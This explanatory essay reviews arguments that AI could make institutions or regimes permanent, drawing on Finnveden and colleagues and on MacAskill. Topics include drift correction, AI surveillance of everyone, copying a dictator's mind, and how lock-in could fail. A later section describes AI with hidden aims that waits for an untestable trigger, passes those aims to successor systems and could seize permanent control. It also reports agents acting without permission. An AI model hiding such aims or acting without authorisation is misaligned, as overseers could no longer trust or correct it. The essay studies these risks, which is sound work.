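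Majority voting among copies of an AI system would correct for random drift. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted on some question, the chance that most of them had drifted would be 0.03%. But voting would not correct an influence that affected every copy, such as a misleading argument. If there were a 1% chance of meeting an argument that misled them all, the chance of a wrong decision would stay above 1%, however many copies voted. One proposed safeguard is to detect such arguments and keep the AI systems away from them, even if this means stopping progress in philosophy.

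Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone from destroying it. The argument assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Its loyal AI systems could then outnumber all other people and machines, and watch them as closely as necessary. The institution might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

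Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. But Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a 300-fold fall, the cost would be about $2.3 trillion a year, or 2% of world output.

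Natural disasters seem less of a threat. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that they destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. AI systems could do better, because they can't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

### How confident the authors are

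The authors are more confident about some parts of the argument than others.

| Part of the argument | Their stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Storing a detailed goal exactly | Seems solid |
| Building AI that pursues the goal | Somewhat less certain, but probably achievable with enough time and effort |
| Preventing drift inside the institution | More likely than not |
| Preventing disruption, once dominant | Seems solid |
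| Lasting millions of years on Earth | Especially confident, because the institution could stop all change |
| Lasting trillions of years | More likely than not possible, unless alien civilisations intervene |

These are all claims about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution, and they say that perhaps almost nobody would want a system its own founders could not later change.

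One general reason to expect some state of the world to become permanent eventually is that small yearly chances add up. If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a stable state, it has a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years. This reasoning requires the stable state to be much harder to leave than to enter. If the world also had a 0.1% chance each year of leaving it, it would spend only half its time there in the long run.

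### What MacAskill adds

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, develops the argument but focuses more on whether values persist than on whether a particular regime does. One of its examples is an AI system that enforces a constitution. Police and military robots would obey the constitution and consult the AI system when the text was unclear. To make sure the system had not drifted, the government could restore its original version, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way.

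AI could also remove the succession problem. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and putting a copy in every position in the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime would never need an heir, so Caplan's dilemma would not arise. But the copies might still fight one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that each copy of a human mind could want happiness or power for itself.

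A ruler who could design future citizens might not need to watch them. MacAskill expects that most new minds will be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents or governments may one day be able to choose children's preferences too. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan says twentieth-century regimes needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn people into willing servants. If a future regime could create willing servants directly, it might be much less violent and much harder to end.

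MacAskill also shows how power might become permanent without anyone ruling the world. If defence became much easier than attack, even a weak state or group could keep what it had. He thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first settled a star system might hold it indefinitely.

Like Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill thinks a government could use each period of secure power to obtain a longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, and the government has a 90% chance of success at each stage, it needs only seven stages to pass 1,000 years and has a 48% chance of getting there. If every stage lasted ten years, it would need 100 stages, and its chance would be about one in 38,000.

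A regime's chance of surviving falls towards zero over time unless later stages of its rule become safer. Past rulers also tried to use their first years in power to secure later ones, yet the median regime lasted only 14 years. MacAskill replies that those rulers died, couldn't control what the next generation wanted and couldn't build institutions that would faithfully pursue their goals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether technology will remove those limits.

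He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ. That figure is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident the events he describes will happen.

### Where the argument could fail

A group might not have aligned AI when it became dominant, because it would probably have to win a race first, using AI it had built quickly. Finnveden and colleagues say a dominant institution could develop its AI slowly and check it thoroughly. But if the earlier AI had hidden aims, it could pass them on to the carefully tested systems it helped to build. In 2026 even the leading developers' agents sometimes acted without permission. If alignment failed, AI systems might end up with permanent control instead of the group.

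Testing might not reveal an AI's hidden aims if the AI waited for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a particular 617-digit number. One proposal is to supervise AI whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested, and to inspect its internal workings. The proposal includes a rough guess, based on invented numbers, that a human-level AI could understand 50,000 of a model's parameters in 50 days. A trillion-parameter model would then take 20 million copies working for 50 days. A world government might be able to afford this, provided that understanding each part was enough to understand the whole.

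Dominance is an assumption, and no group has it in 2026. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. Such an institution might be unusually vulnerable to hacking. The paper's main uncertainty about security is that one attack could cause worldwide damage in a centralised system but not in a divided one.

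A perfectly preserved goal can still be ambiguous. If an institution exists to preserve democracy and people learn to copy their minds, it has to decide whether someone with a million copies gets a million votes. The founders' stored minds might disagree, or their answer might depend on which argument they heard first. Finnveden and colleagues would let a central group of stored minds choose one interpretation for everyone. That would prevent a split, but the choice could be arbitrary and therefore impossible to predict from the original goal. Ambiguity matters much less to a group that only wants to stay in power.

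New technology can also bring an institution's goals into conflict. Suppose an institution wants to keep power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new way of communicating leads most people to want a different government, the institution has to give up at least one of these goals.

An institution could avoid such problems by stopping technological and social change, but this is safe only if it has no rivals. Japan almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no rivals on Earth, but if it stopped technological change too early, it could not leave the planet before the sun made it uninhabitable. A group that was only ahead of its rivals could not stop change, because they would overtake it.

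A group that allowed rapid change would face a different danger, that of losing power quickly. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Finnveden and colleagues quote, describes a society of digital minds that might live through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year. If its institutions had an even chance of lasting 1,000 years of that experience, a human ruler would have an even chance of losing power within one calendar year. Finnveden and colleagues instead conclude from this example that rulers would have a strong reason to make their institutions far more stable than any in the past.

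Hanson also doubts that large organisations can adapt indefinitely. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he writes that software "rots" as programmers keep changing it to suit new conditions. Each change depends on earlier ones, so the next is more likely to break something, and eventually it is easier to start again. Minds, companies and legal systems may decay similarly. New companies replace those that can no longer adapt in a competitive economy, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

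Restoring a mind from an original copy would reverse its decay, but it would also erase what the mind had learned and leave in place the laws, records and machines that had accumulated around it. A government could try to create internal competition by regularly building new departments from scratch and replacing old ones that worked less well. It would then have to check that each new department still pursued the original goal, and departments facing closure might be powerful enough to prevent their replacement. Complete stagnation would avoid this kind of decay because nobody would be changing the system. Without a rival to exploit its weakness, even a badly decayed government might stay in power for a very long time.
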